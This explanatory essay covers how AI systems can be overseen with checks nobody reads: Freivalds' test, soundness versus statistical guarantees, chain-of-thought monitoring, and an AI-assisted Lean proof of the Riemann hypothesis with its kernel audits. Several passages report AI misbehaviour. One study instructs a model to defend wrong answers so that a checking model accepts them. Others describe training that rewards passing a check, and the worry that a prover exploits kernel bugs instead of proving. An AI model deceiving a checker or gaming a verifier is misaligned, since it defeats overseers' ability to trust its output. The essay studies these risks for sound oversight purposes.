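# Overseeing AI with checks that no human understands

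## How a check can be trusted without being understood

Overseeing an AI system means finding out whether it does what people want, and stepping in when it does not. People have mostly done this by reading and judging the answers, programs or arguments it produces. This works as long as the material is *readable*, meaning that a competent person could follow it in the time available and say why it supports the conclusion. But AI systems now produce proofs, programs and records of their own work that are too long for anyone to follow, and their inner workings consist of billions of numbers with no evident meaning.

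Computer scientists have dealt with a version of this problem for about fifty years by using *checks*. A check is a procedure that takes a system or its output and returns a verdict, such as accept or reject, or a score. Some checks deserve almost complete confidence even though nobody understands the material they examine. Others are trusted only because they have worked well so far, which may not last. A small example from 1977 shows how anyone can be sure of a result that nobody has looked through.

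### Freivalds' test

A matrix is a table of numbers. To multiply two square tables A and B, a program pairs each row of A with each column of B, multiplies the matching entries and adds the products. For tables with n rows and n columns, this schoolbook method needs about n³ multiplications, which is a billion for n = 1,000. Suppose a contractor sends back a table C and says that it equals AB. Doing the multiplication again would show whether it does, but would repeat the work the contractor was hired to do.

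The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a faster way to check whether C equals AB. The checker tosses a coin for each column to make a list r of n zeros and ones, then multiplies B by r and multiplies A by the result to get A(Br). The checker also multiplies C by r and compares Cr with A(Br). If C equals AB, the two results agree for every possible r, so any difference proves that C is wrong. Each of the three multiplications involves a table and a single column of numbers and takes about n² steps, so the whole trial takes about three million steps, compared with a billion for multiplying A by B in full.

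Take A with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Let the contractor's C have a 51 where the 50 should be. If the coins give r = (0, 1), then Br = (6, 8) and A(Br) = (1×6 + 2×8, 3×6 + 4×8) = (22, 50), while Cr = (22, 51). The error is out. Two coins allow four possible lists, and the wrong C gets past two of them:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
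|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | pass |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | pass |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | fail |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | fail |

A craftier contractor might try to make errors cancel. If the bottom row of C is (44, 49), with the first entry too high by 1 and the second too low by 1, C now passes for r = (1, 1). But it fails for (1, 0), where the earlier version passed, so it still has a two in four chance of passing.

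A wrong product of any size passes the check with probability at most one half. *CSE525*, Alexandrova and Lei's (2013) notes for a University of Washington course on randomized algorithms, gives a short argument for this. If the claim is false, the difference AB − C contains at least one nonzero entry d, in some row i and column j. Once all the coins except the j-th have been tossed, row i of the difference multiplied by r equals a fixed amount plus the contribution of the j-th coin, which is either 0 or d. The two possible totals differ, so at most one of them is zero, and the false product can pass only if the total is zero. The j-th coin therefore exposes the error with probability at least one half, however the other coins fell.

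Each further trial with fresh coin flips at least halves a false product's chance of passing them all, so after 20 trials that chance is at most 1 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. For the thousand-row table, 20 trials take about 60 million steps, still far below a billion. Drawing the entries of r from a larger range also helps. Alexandrova and Lei note that with d possible values instead of two (in a number system of that size), a false product's chance of passing a single trial drops to 1/d.

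However, the person checking must have C in hand before tossing any coins. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a paper on auditing the computations of AI systems, points out that the error bound applies to a fixed incorrect product. A contractor who knew in advance that r would be (1, 1) could send the table with 44 and 49 in it and pass every time.

### The parts of a check

Every check, including Freivalds' test, has four parts. The *specification* is the exact statement that the check certifies, here AB = C. The *certificate* is the material that the check works through, here the three tables. The *checker* is the program, trained model or protocol that examines the certificate and produces the *verdict*. For Freivalds' test, the checker is a few lines of code and a supply of coin tosses.

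A person can understand some of these parts and not others. Someone who has followed the coin argument knows exactly what the claim is and why the checker works, but doesn't know what is in C or how the contractor produced it. The contractor may have used a brilliant new algorithm, or a buggy one that happened to give the right answer this time.

*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) proposed building software on this principle. A certifying program returns each answer with a certificate that shows this particular answer is right. One example is a program that decides whether every point in a network can be colored red or green so that each link joins two different colors. If the answer is yes, the coloring itself is the certificate. If the answer is no, the program returns a closed loop with an odd number of links. Alternating red and green around such a loop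 would require the starting point to be both colors, so no valid coloring exists. The checker only has to confirm that the loop is in the network and that its length is odd.

The user in this example doesn't need to understand the search that found the loop, or to know that every uncolorable network contains such a loop. In *Certifying Algorithms*, a set of slides on the same idea, Mehlhorn even suggests keeping the program secret and publishing only the checker. But for McConnell and colleagues, the checker must be simple, and it is equally important that the user can easily see why the certificate proves the answer.

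Such methods transfer trust "from a complex, unverified program to a simple, verified validator," according to the survey *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*. The survey also describes a stranger case, the zero-knowledge proof. This is an exchange of questions and answers designed to convince the person checking, with high probability, that a claim is true, while revealing nothing about why.

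AI produces other combinations of checker and certificate. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, came in November 2026 with the help of AI, and only as code for a computer to check. People understand that checker well, but not the certificate. With a probe, a small classifier trained on a network's internal numbers, people can read neither the certificate nor, in any useful sense, the checker. A debate between two AI systems may consist of plain sentences that any judge could read individually, but too many for a judge to read them all.

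Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, use "verifiability without transparency" to describe the general aim of letting a person decide whether to accept a claim by checking its consequences or its supporting argument, without seeing inside the system that made it. How reasonable this is depends on what kind of guarantee comes with the verdict.

### Soundness, and two kinds of guarantee

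A check is *sound* if it never accepts something false, or does so only with a stated small probability. Freivalds' test with 20 trials is sound with an error probability below one in a million. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (2026) calls the opposite mistake, rejecting an honest proof of something true, a completeness error. Freivalds' test never makes this error. The two errors have to be considered separately because a checker that rejects everything is perfectly sound but useless.

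A check can also be sound but detect errors so rarely that it takes too many repetitions to be practical. Zhang and colleagues imagine an organizer who wants to know whether an AI-written conference schedule is free of conflicts. The organizer lists every requirement the schedule must meet (this speaker is free at ten, these two sessions do not overlap), draws one at random, checks it, and repeats. If there are 100 requirements and the schedule breaks just one, each draw has a 1 in 100 chance of finding it. If the organizer also carries out only nine in ten checks correctly, the schedule has to pass more than 300 checks before the chance of accepting a bad one falls to 5%. Freivalds' test needs far fewer trials because each trial combines the entries of each row into a sum instead of inspecting them one at a time. At least half of all possible trials will therefore detect a single wrong number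 among a million.

Both of these are *worst-case guarantees*, which means they hold for every input, including inputs someone chose to defeat the check. The coin argument holds no matter how many entries were wrong, how large the errors were, or whether they came from a bug or fraud.

A *statistical guarantee* is an error rate measured on samples, and it is valid for further cases from the same source. Most checks on AI systems have this kind of guarantee or none. Zhang and colleagues report a case in which one language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) questioned another and decided whether to accept its answers. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 answered, and Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company, checked. Sonnet initially got 47 of 198 difficult science questions from a test called GPQA Diamond wrong. Haiku accepted 7 of those wrong answers unchanged, about 15%, and 67% of the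 right ones. The check was not reliable, but acceptance was some evidence that an answer was right.

The same pair then worked through 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test. The checking model accepted 32% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones. Its approval was no evidence that an answer was right, and may have been weak evidence that it was wrong, though chance could just about explain a difference of that size. The change of test is an example of *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases on which people built or tested a check and the cases on which they use it. Anyone who relied on the 15% measured on the science questions would have been off by a factor of about two on the harder exam, and nothing in the check's output would have shown the error.

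Zhang and colleagues also tested deliberate deception in two more runs on the science questions, instructing the answering model to defend a wrong answer. The checking model accepted 6% of these defenses in one version and 9% in the other. These rates cover only two ways of deceiving, so they do not limit how well another strategy might do, whereas Freivalds' bound covers all strategies.

Even a perfect guarantee covers only what its specification requires. The *specification gap* is the difference between those requirements and what people wanted to be assured of. For example, the obvious specification for sorting a list of numbers is that the output be in order, smallest first. A program that throws the list away and prints a row of zeros satisfies it. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* gives the full specification, which also requires the output to be a rearrangement of the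 input. This second requirement is easy to forget, and a sound check of the first would not reveal that it was missing. Checking the order takes one quick pass, but checking for rearrangement is about as hard as sorting unless the program also supplies a certificate, in this case a list showing where each number came from.

### Language models and what they write

The gap is wider with AI, and a rough account of how a language model works helps explain why. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, first by having the model predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, and later by having it practice tasks where developers reward good results. When someone types a question, the model turns each fragment of it into a list of numbers and passes these lists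 through dozens of layers, each of which multiplies them by tables of weights and applies other simple operations. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next fragment. The model picks one fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

The network's *activations* are the lists of numbers it computes while producing its output. Anyone who runs the model can print them, but they aren't labeled to show which relate to geography and which relate to whether the model is about to mislead someone.

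Much of this computation is matrix multiplication, so Freivalds' test applies to it directly. *Maverick* (2026) uses the test as part of a scheme for checking language-model computations done by an outside party, but notes that when the job is to multiply a matrix by a single column, the test takes as much computation as the job. *Sable* (2026) uses cryptography for a similar purpose. A customer who sends a prompt to a hosted model cannot tell from the reply whether the company quietly substituted a cheaper model. *Sable* describes how a server can attach a proof that the text is exactly what a particular function yields, given the prompt, a random seed that the server did not choose, and weights the company has publicly committed to. Such proofs have required a lot of computation. An earlier system could prove a single run of a model with up to 13 billion weights in under fifteen minutes.

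A proof like that is worth having, but it certifies only that the model ran as advertised. It doesn't show that the text is true or that acting on it is a good idea. If the advertised model is prone to lying, the proof can be valid even when the text is a lie.

To find out what a model is up to, overseers have leaned on a different resource. Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer or act: a plan, some intermediate steps, second thoughts. This text is often called a chain of thought, and for an overseer it is a gift, because it is readable. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, called it a unique opportunity for AI safety and recommended watching it for signs of intended misbehavior. The paper also warned that the opportunity might be fragile. *Monitoring Monitorability*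 later found that monitors with access to the reasoning did better in practical settings than monitors that saw only a model's actions. By late 2026 it was typical, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), to have one AI system review both the actions and the reasoning text of another. (AISI is the AI Security Institute, a research body inside the British government.)

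Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in December, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties this kind of monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Their evidence came from the institute's tests of new models before release.

People will still read what AI systems produce, but oversight will depend less on reading and will often depend instead on checks whose certificates nobody reads. Developers will also be tempted to use such checks in training. If they reward a model for passing a check, training favors whatever passes, whether or not it has the quality the check was supposed to detect. A worst-case guarantee still holds in this case, because it already allows for inputs chosen to defeat the check. An error rate measured before the training may not apply afterward, because the training has changed the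 model.

Four questions, then, are worth putting to any check that people propose to trust without following it:

1. What exactly does the verdict certify, and how far is that from what people wanted to know?
2. Why does anyone trust the checker? There may be a proof, as with Freivalds, or a long record of use, or a score on a test set.
3. Does the guarantee survive distribution shift, and does it survive a system that has had training to pass?
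4. What must a person still understand for the verdict to be of use?

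## The Riemann hypothesis proof that only computers have read

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note saying that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He released the proof without a paper, as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that the proof is correct in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

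Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number s (one with a real and an imaginary part) and returns another. When the real part of s is above 1, the function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …, and a standard construction extends it to all other values of s except 1. The function equals zero at every negative even number. Riemann guessed that the real part of s is exactly ½ at all the other zeros. The positions of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread, and thousands of published results assume that Riemann was right.

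Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, describes an archive of 175,187 files with around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. Someone who read a line every second for forty hours a week would need more than two years to finish it. Alpöge drafted a prose version with Claude, but it ran past 250,000 pages and he chose not to publish it. He also wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

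Other people have started trying to make the proof readable. An illustrated guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, divides it into 14 components, with one hard estimate about sums over primes and two well-understood steps from that estimate to the hypothesis. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten Lean proof of about 76,000 lines (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). Rubinstein has also been writing an account in the style of ordinary number theory, with help from several AI systems. The second draft had 265 pages and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright. For now, people believe the theorem because computers have checked the proof, and whether that amounts to knowing it is disputed.

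### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematicians normally leave out steps that a trained reader can supply, but a formal proof includes every step. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers generally do the checking because there are so many steps. Writing such proofs used to be very slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and came to 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had produced in 11 days.

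Lean treats a statement as a type, and a proof as an object of that type, much as a programming language treats 7 as an object of the type "whole number". Checking a proof means checking that the object has the type it is supposed to have. Here is a complete theorem with its proof:

```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

In words, the theorem is that if P and Q both hold, then Q and P both hold. The letter h stands for a given proof of "P and Q", which consists of h.1, a proof of P, and h.2, a proof of Q. The part after the := sign builds a proof of "Q and P" by putting these components in the opposite order, because Lean's rule for "and" requires a proof of the left-hand statement followed by a proof of the right-hand one. If h.1 came first, there would be a proof of P where the rule requires a proof of Q, and Lean would reject the theorem.

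Lean users call such an object a *proof term* and rarely write long ones by hand. Instead, they write short commands called tactics, such as an instruction to simplify an equation, and a large program called the elaborator runs these commands and assembles the term. The elaborator is complicated, anyone can extend it, and it may well have bugs. But the finished term, which is the certificate here, then has to go through the checker, a much smaller program called the *kernel* that applies a fixed set of rules to every step. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own kernels, describes the kernel as the minimum machinery needed to build objects in Lean's logic.

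It therefore doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof, or why, because the kernel's rules give the same result whether it comes from a great mathematician, a fraud or a random number generator. The Riemann announcement came a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, and Maier points out that Alpöge's note rejects the cynical reading of the timing. That timing would be a fair reason for doubt if we had only the word of an author who could not yet explain the whole argument.

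Every proof also needs axioms to start from. Lean's library uses three. One treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, another lets a proof pick out an object once it has shown that such an object exists, and the third treats related objects as the same (as with 1/2 and 2/4). Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, that lets people leave a hole in a proof and come back to it. A Lean command lists the axioms behind any theorem, and the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that a hole in the theorem's proof, or in anything that proof relies on, appears in this list as an extra axiom.

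### Does the formal statement say the right thing?

Eight days before the Riemann announcement, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on the blog Xena. Buzzard's post sets out four questions to ask about any such claim, especially when AI wrote the code:

1. Does the formal statement match the statement people have in mind?
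2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

Programs can do most of the work on the last three, but a person has to judge whether the formal statement is the intended one.

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a short piece of Lean code that seems to express this claim. It states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. The code compiles, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0. If a = b = c = 0 and n = 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ and cⁿ both equal 0.

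That slip would come to light as soon as anyone tried to prove the statement, since a sound kernel accepts no proof of a false statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone fixed the definition by requiring a, b and c to be positive, but accidentally also required c to be smaller than a. Then cⁿ is smaller than aⁿ, so aⁿ + bⁿ cannot equal cⁿ, and the proof takes a line or two. The kernel would correctly accept it, and someone could announce a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

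The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis existed long before the proof. It is part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, which has over 700 contributors. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that added it. The statement, which takes two lines of code, is that any complex number s with ζ(s) = 0 has real part ½, unless s equals 1 or is a negative even number.

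Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through this statement clause by clause. Without the clause about negative even numbers, it would be false, because ζ(−2) = 0 and the real part of −2 is not ½. Another clause excludes s = 1, where the zeta function has no value. A function in Lean must have a value everywhere, and Lean defines 1/0 to be 0, so its zeta function has a meaningless value at 1, about −0.977. Loeffler's original statement did not exclude s = 1, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the meaningless value had been 0, that version would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. The value isn't 0, so the clause makes no difference, and Mathlib also contains a proof of that.

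Alpöge's archive also proves four other theorems, most of them about Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function. The statements of all five theorems take up about twenty lines, and a person mainly has to read those lines closely. They rely on Mathlib's definitions, which specialists had already reviewed.

The classification of finite simple groups is a much more worrying case. Groups describe symmetry, and all finite groups are built from the finite simple ones. The theorem lists every finite simple group. They form some infinite families, plus 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof. Stating the theorem in Lean requires defining every group on the list, and Mathlib lacks most of the sporadic groups. Axiom's statement therefore relies on Tau Ceti, a library of Lean code written by AI. By Buzzard's account, the file with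 the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of that library, about 5,600 of which contain the definitions that give the statement its meaning. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully.

Buzzard adds that by far the strongest evidence for the statement is that Axiom's code proves it. The proof is good evidence that no group is missing from the list. If the definition of a sporadic group were wrong and described some other group, the real one would be missing, and the statement would be false and therefore unprovable. But the proof is no evidence that the list contains nothing extra. If one of the 5,600 lines were so loose that every group satisfied the definition, the theorem would be true but trivial to prove and worthless. A formal conjecture lacks even this partial support because it has no proof. Buzzard mentions a proposed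 Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, that needs over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib.

Lean code can pass its check without stating the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Of 290 theorems that came with code, Buzzard found about 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of the papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, in full generality, but the main theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement in its own right. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main results, but a reader who saw a paper, a folder of Lean code and a successful check could easily have assumed so.

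Even when the formal statement is right, a successful check may not show that the accompanying written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, point out that an AI asked to translate a written argument into Lean may find a different proof of the same theorem, so the code compiles whether or not the written argument is valid. They show that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to the written one. Torres (2026) observes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the Riemann proof avoids this problem because there is no written proof to compare.

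### From source code to a valid proof

To compile the code, Lean runs all the tactics, assembles the proof terms and submits them to the kernel. Large proofs require powerful hardware. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He declined to comment on the proof until the company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the code compiled. He also ran the code in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, because compiling a Lean file can run arbitrary commands and could in theory delete everything on the disk.

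All 175,187 files in the Riemann archive had compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC on the day of its release, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a public log of the checks kept by Andrew Sutherland of MIT. Within a day, dozens of people had also compiled the archive and produced the same exported proof, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities. The export is a plain file of about 62 gigabytes. It contains the proof terms without the tactics that generated them, and it has no code that could interfere with a checker.

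A theorem that compiles and has the right name may still be the wrong theorem. Lean lets users define new notation and change how it interprets existing notation, so a malicious file could contain a line that looks like the Riemann hypothesis but means something trivial. The Lean Language Reference recommends a tool called Comparator for such cases. A person writes the intended statement in a separate "challenge" file, using only trusted definitions. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, exports it, and checks outside the sandbox that it proves the challenge statement. The user also lists the axioms that the proof may use, as the tool's page on Reservoir shows.

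For the Riemann proof, volunteers wrote a challenge file that imports only Mathlib, and two separate tools confirmed that the statements matched. Sutherland also compared the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official ones and found them identical byte for byte. A more direct audit, *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026), wrote the hypothesis out in full, without using Mathlib's name for it, and had Lean derive this version from Alpöge's theorem. Lean accepted the derivation, which used only the same three standard axioms.

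Buzzard's last question, whether the proof is valid, is about the kernel itself. A kernel is a program and may have bugs, so the volunteers ran several kernels written by different people. By late evening UTC on 20 November, Sutherland had these results:

| Kernel | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | the compiled files, one by one | accepted all 175,187 |
| Lean's official kernel | the exported proof | still running |
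| nanoda, written in Rust | the exported proof | accepted in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads |
| lean4lean, written in Lean | the compiled files, one by one | accepted all 175,187, five of them only with a higher limit on computing steps |
| con-leche, latest version | the exported proof | accepted in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| con-leche and con-ron, as shipped with Lean | the exported proof | declined: no support for one kind of definition in it |

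None of the kernels rejected anything. The joint statement of 21 November lists the official kernel among those that had checked the exported proof, although Maier reported that this kernel's run on the full export had reached no verdict by the next morning. The missing verdict matters less than it might, because the same kernel had already checked every compiled file. Rubinstein also did a complete run of Sernau's shortened proof through Comparator. It took five hours, and all six kernels that Comparator used accepted the proof.

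### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

These precautions make sense given what had happened that July. The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, the sequence goes 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Nobody has found a starting number that doesn't reach 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, made with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. The proof had no holes, and both the official kernel and nanoda, the main independent one, accepted it.

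The proof was bogus. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), written by the creator of Lean, traces its acceptance to a flaw in how the official kernel handled nested inductive types. An inductive type is a kind of object defined by listing the ways to build one. It is nested if the new objects also appear inside some other structure, as when a tree consists of a label and a list of smaller trees. The kernel deals with a nested type by generating a simpler auxiliary type. If the outer structure had a parameter that none of its parts used, the auxiliary type omitted that parameter and the kernel never checked it, so an expression there that broke the rules could go undetected.

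Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of "False", Lean's name for a statement that can never be true. Everything follows from a contradiction, so a kernel that accepts a proof of False will accept a proof of anything. The same trick would have "proved" both the Riemann hypothesis and its negation. The developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report.

Nanoda did check the neglected parameter, but it had a different bug in how it handled expressions that pick one component out of a structure. Its developer had fixed this a week before anyone reported the official kernel's bug, but the version that accepted the Collatz proof predated the fix. The official kernel never checked the proof's rule-breaking expression, and the old nanoda accepted exactly that kind of expression. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the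 AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

This affects how much to trust a proof that several kernels accept. If bugs caused errors at random, two independent kernels would rarely go wrong on the same proof. But someone trying to get a false proof accepted can search for one that triggers bugs in both. Kernels may also share flaws. Lean4lean had copied the official kernel's handling of inductive types, including the bug, so its agreement would have added no assurance.

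Lawrence Paulson, who created a rival proof assistant called Isabelle, drew a harsher lesson in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). He argued that Lean has too much in its kernel. Other systems derive inductive types from a handful of axioms. This is laborious, but a mistake in the derivation cannot produce a contradiction, because the small kernel still checks every step. He also knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had searched the Lean kernel with an AI system specialized in security and found several more programming mistakes, all of which nanoda caught. Nobody had used these mistakes in a false proof, so Paulson's observation still holds, but they are evidence that a second kernel helps. De Moura doesn't dispute that the bug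 was serious, but he considers it an error in the program, not a flaw in the underlying logic.

The false proof worked by sending a definition straight to the kernel, bypassing the elaborator, which would have caught the error. Some people suggested closing this route, but de Moura rejected the idea. He replied that an attacker could also write compiled files directly or tamper with memory, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions by itself.

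Parts of Lean other than the kernel can also mislead a user. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows a nonsensical short proof of the theorem next to the blue check marks that Lean uses to signal success. The cause was a bug in how Lean splits strings of text, not a fault in the kernel's logic. The bug was present in all stable versions up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile the Riemann archive. Anyone who had seen only a successful compilation would have had reason to worry, so it was important to run separate kernels on the exported file.

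### Kernels with their own correctness proofs

*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that in 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs in kernels and were also writing more and longer proofs. People began to wonder whether a model told to prove something hard might look for a bug instead. This is a mathematical case of the worry about systems trained to pass a check. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, had not seen an AI agent look for a bug instead of a proof unless explicitly asked to. As a precaution, the Lean Language Reference puts AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed in the same category as malicious ones.

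One response was to have more kernels. A public collection, the Lean Kernel Arena, had 36 by early December. But as the Collatz case showed, adding kernels makes an attack harder without ruling it out. Breitner wanted a kernel with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem.

Breitner's first attempt, in July, resembled the certifying programs of McConnell and colleagues. He had Claude modify nanoda so that it would justify each step with a small proof in set theory, the standard foundation of mathematics. If the modified kernel accepted a theorem, the user would also have a set-theoretic argument for that theorem, even if the kernel had bugs. The method worked for a good part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow, and he gave it up.

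The kernel that came out of this work, con-leche, has a single proof that covers every theorem it will ever check. Claude wrote both the kernel and its proof under Breitner's close supervision (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. In the model, each Lean type is interpreted as a set, each object of that type is a member of the set, and all the rules hold. The statement False corresponds to the empty set. A proof of False would have to be a member of that set, which has no members, so con-leche can never accept one. If the program runs as written, this rules out the Collatz trick and any other that ends in a contradiction.

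Such proofs usually make software slower, since people tend to choose the simplest program they can reason about. But con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, executing about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel. Since October, Lean has come with four additional kernels, including con-leche, and a single command runs them all on a user's proof.

Claude helped to write both the Riemann proof and con-leche, a kernel that approved it. But the official kernel checked con-leche's own proof like any other Lean proof, so who wrote that proof matters no more than who wrote the Riemann proof. People do have to read the short specification that states what the proof shows about con-leche, because a valid proof of a wrong specification would give no protection.

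### What the correctness proofs assume

Con-leche's proof is about the program's Lean source code. The computer runs the Lean compiler's translation of that code, together with supporting code that handles memory and very large numbers. A bug in either could give a wrong verdict even though the proof is right. To guard against this, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and then proved with a tool called Aeneas that the new version, con-ron, follows con-leche's checking method. Rust has its own compiler, and de Moura considers it very unlikely that the same bug exists in both, so he recommends running the two kernels together. This is the old argument about independent checkers, but the room for error is much smaller because the proof has already dealt with mistakes in the checking method. The hardware must work too, though different people ran the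 Riemann checks on different machines.

The reasoning is also circular, because the official kernel, whose bugs made con-leche necessary, checked con-leche's correctness proof. A false Riemann proof could get through this way only if the official kernel had accepted a faulty proof about con-leche, that proof hid a real flaw in con-leche, and the Riemann proof exploited the flaw while also passing nanoda and the official kernel. This is possible, but nobody has suggested how it could have happened.

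The remaining assumption is that set theory is consistent, meaning that its axioms don't lead to a contradiction. Earlier work by Benjamin Werner and Mario Carneiro showed that Lean's logic is consistent exactly if the usual axioms of set theory remain consistent when combined with an axiom that there are infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals". These are infinite sizes so large that the usual axioms cannot prove they exist. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) proves a closer correspondence between Lean's logic and this extended set theory. Both prove exactly the same statements of second-order arithmetic, which are statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers.

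The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to Robin's inequality, which limits how large the sum of a whole number's divisors can be. Maier reports that volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with an existing formalization to derive the inequality, and that the result also passed a full Comparator run. So if the kernels checked the proof correctly, the hypothesis follows from the usual axioms of set theory plus the axiom about inaccessible cardinals. No kernel can remove this last assumption by proof. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so any proof that Lean's logic is consistent must start from axioms at least as strong in some respect as Lean's own.

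## Whether an unread proof gives knowledge

Mathematicians have argued about whether an unread proof gives knowledge since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-color theorem. Under this theorem, any flat map can be colored with four colors so that countries sharing a border always differ. Appel and Haken supposed that some maps need five colors and considered the smallest of them. They showed that it must contain at least one arrangement of countries from a fixed list. For every arrangement on the list, they also showed how to shrink the map at that spot, color the smaller map with four colors and turn the result into a four-coloring of the original. The smallest map that needs five colors could therefore be colored with four, which is a contradiction, so no map needs five.

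*Truth Without Comprehension* (Yu and Jia, 2025) gives the number of arrangements in the list as 1,936. A computer confirmed that the shrinking step works for each one, a check that nobody could have repeated by hand.

### Tymoczko's argument and the replies

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that anyone who accepts this proof has changed what counts as mathematical knowledge. His argument runs roughly as follows:

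1. A proof is *surveyable*: a mathematician can go through all of it and see that it establishes its conclusion.
2. Nobody can survey the computer's part of the four-color proof.
3. Mathematicians are nevertheless right to believe the theorem.
4. Their only grounds for believing the computer's part are that a machine ran a certain program and reported success, and that such machines and programs are reliable.
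5. People learn facts of that sort by observation, as they do in physics.

Belief in the four-color theorem rests partly on experiment. Either the theorem has no proof, or the word "proof" has taken on a new meaning. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians whose greatest colleague, Simon, announces results that nobody else can follow. Soon the others justify difficult steps in their papers with the words "Simon says". He argued that an appeal to a computer has the same form. We have better evidence for trusting computers than the Martians have for trusting Simon, but it is still evidence about how a machine behaves.

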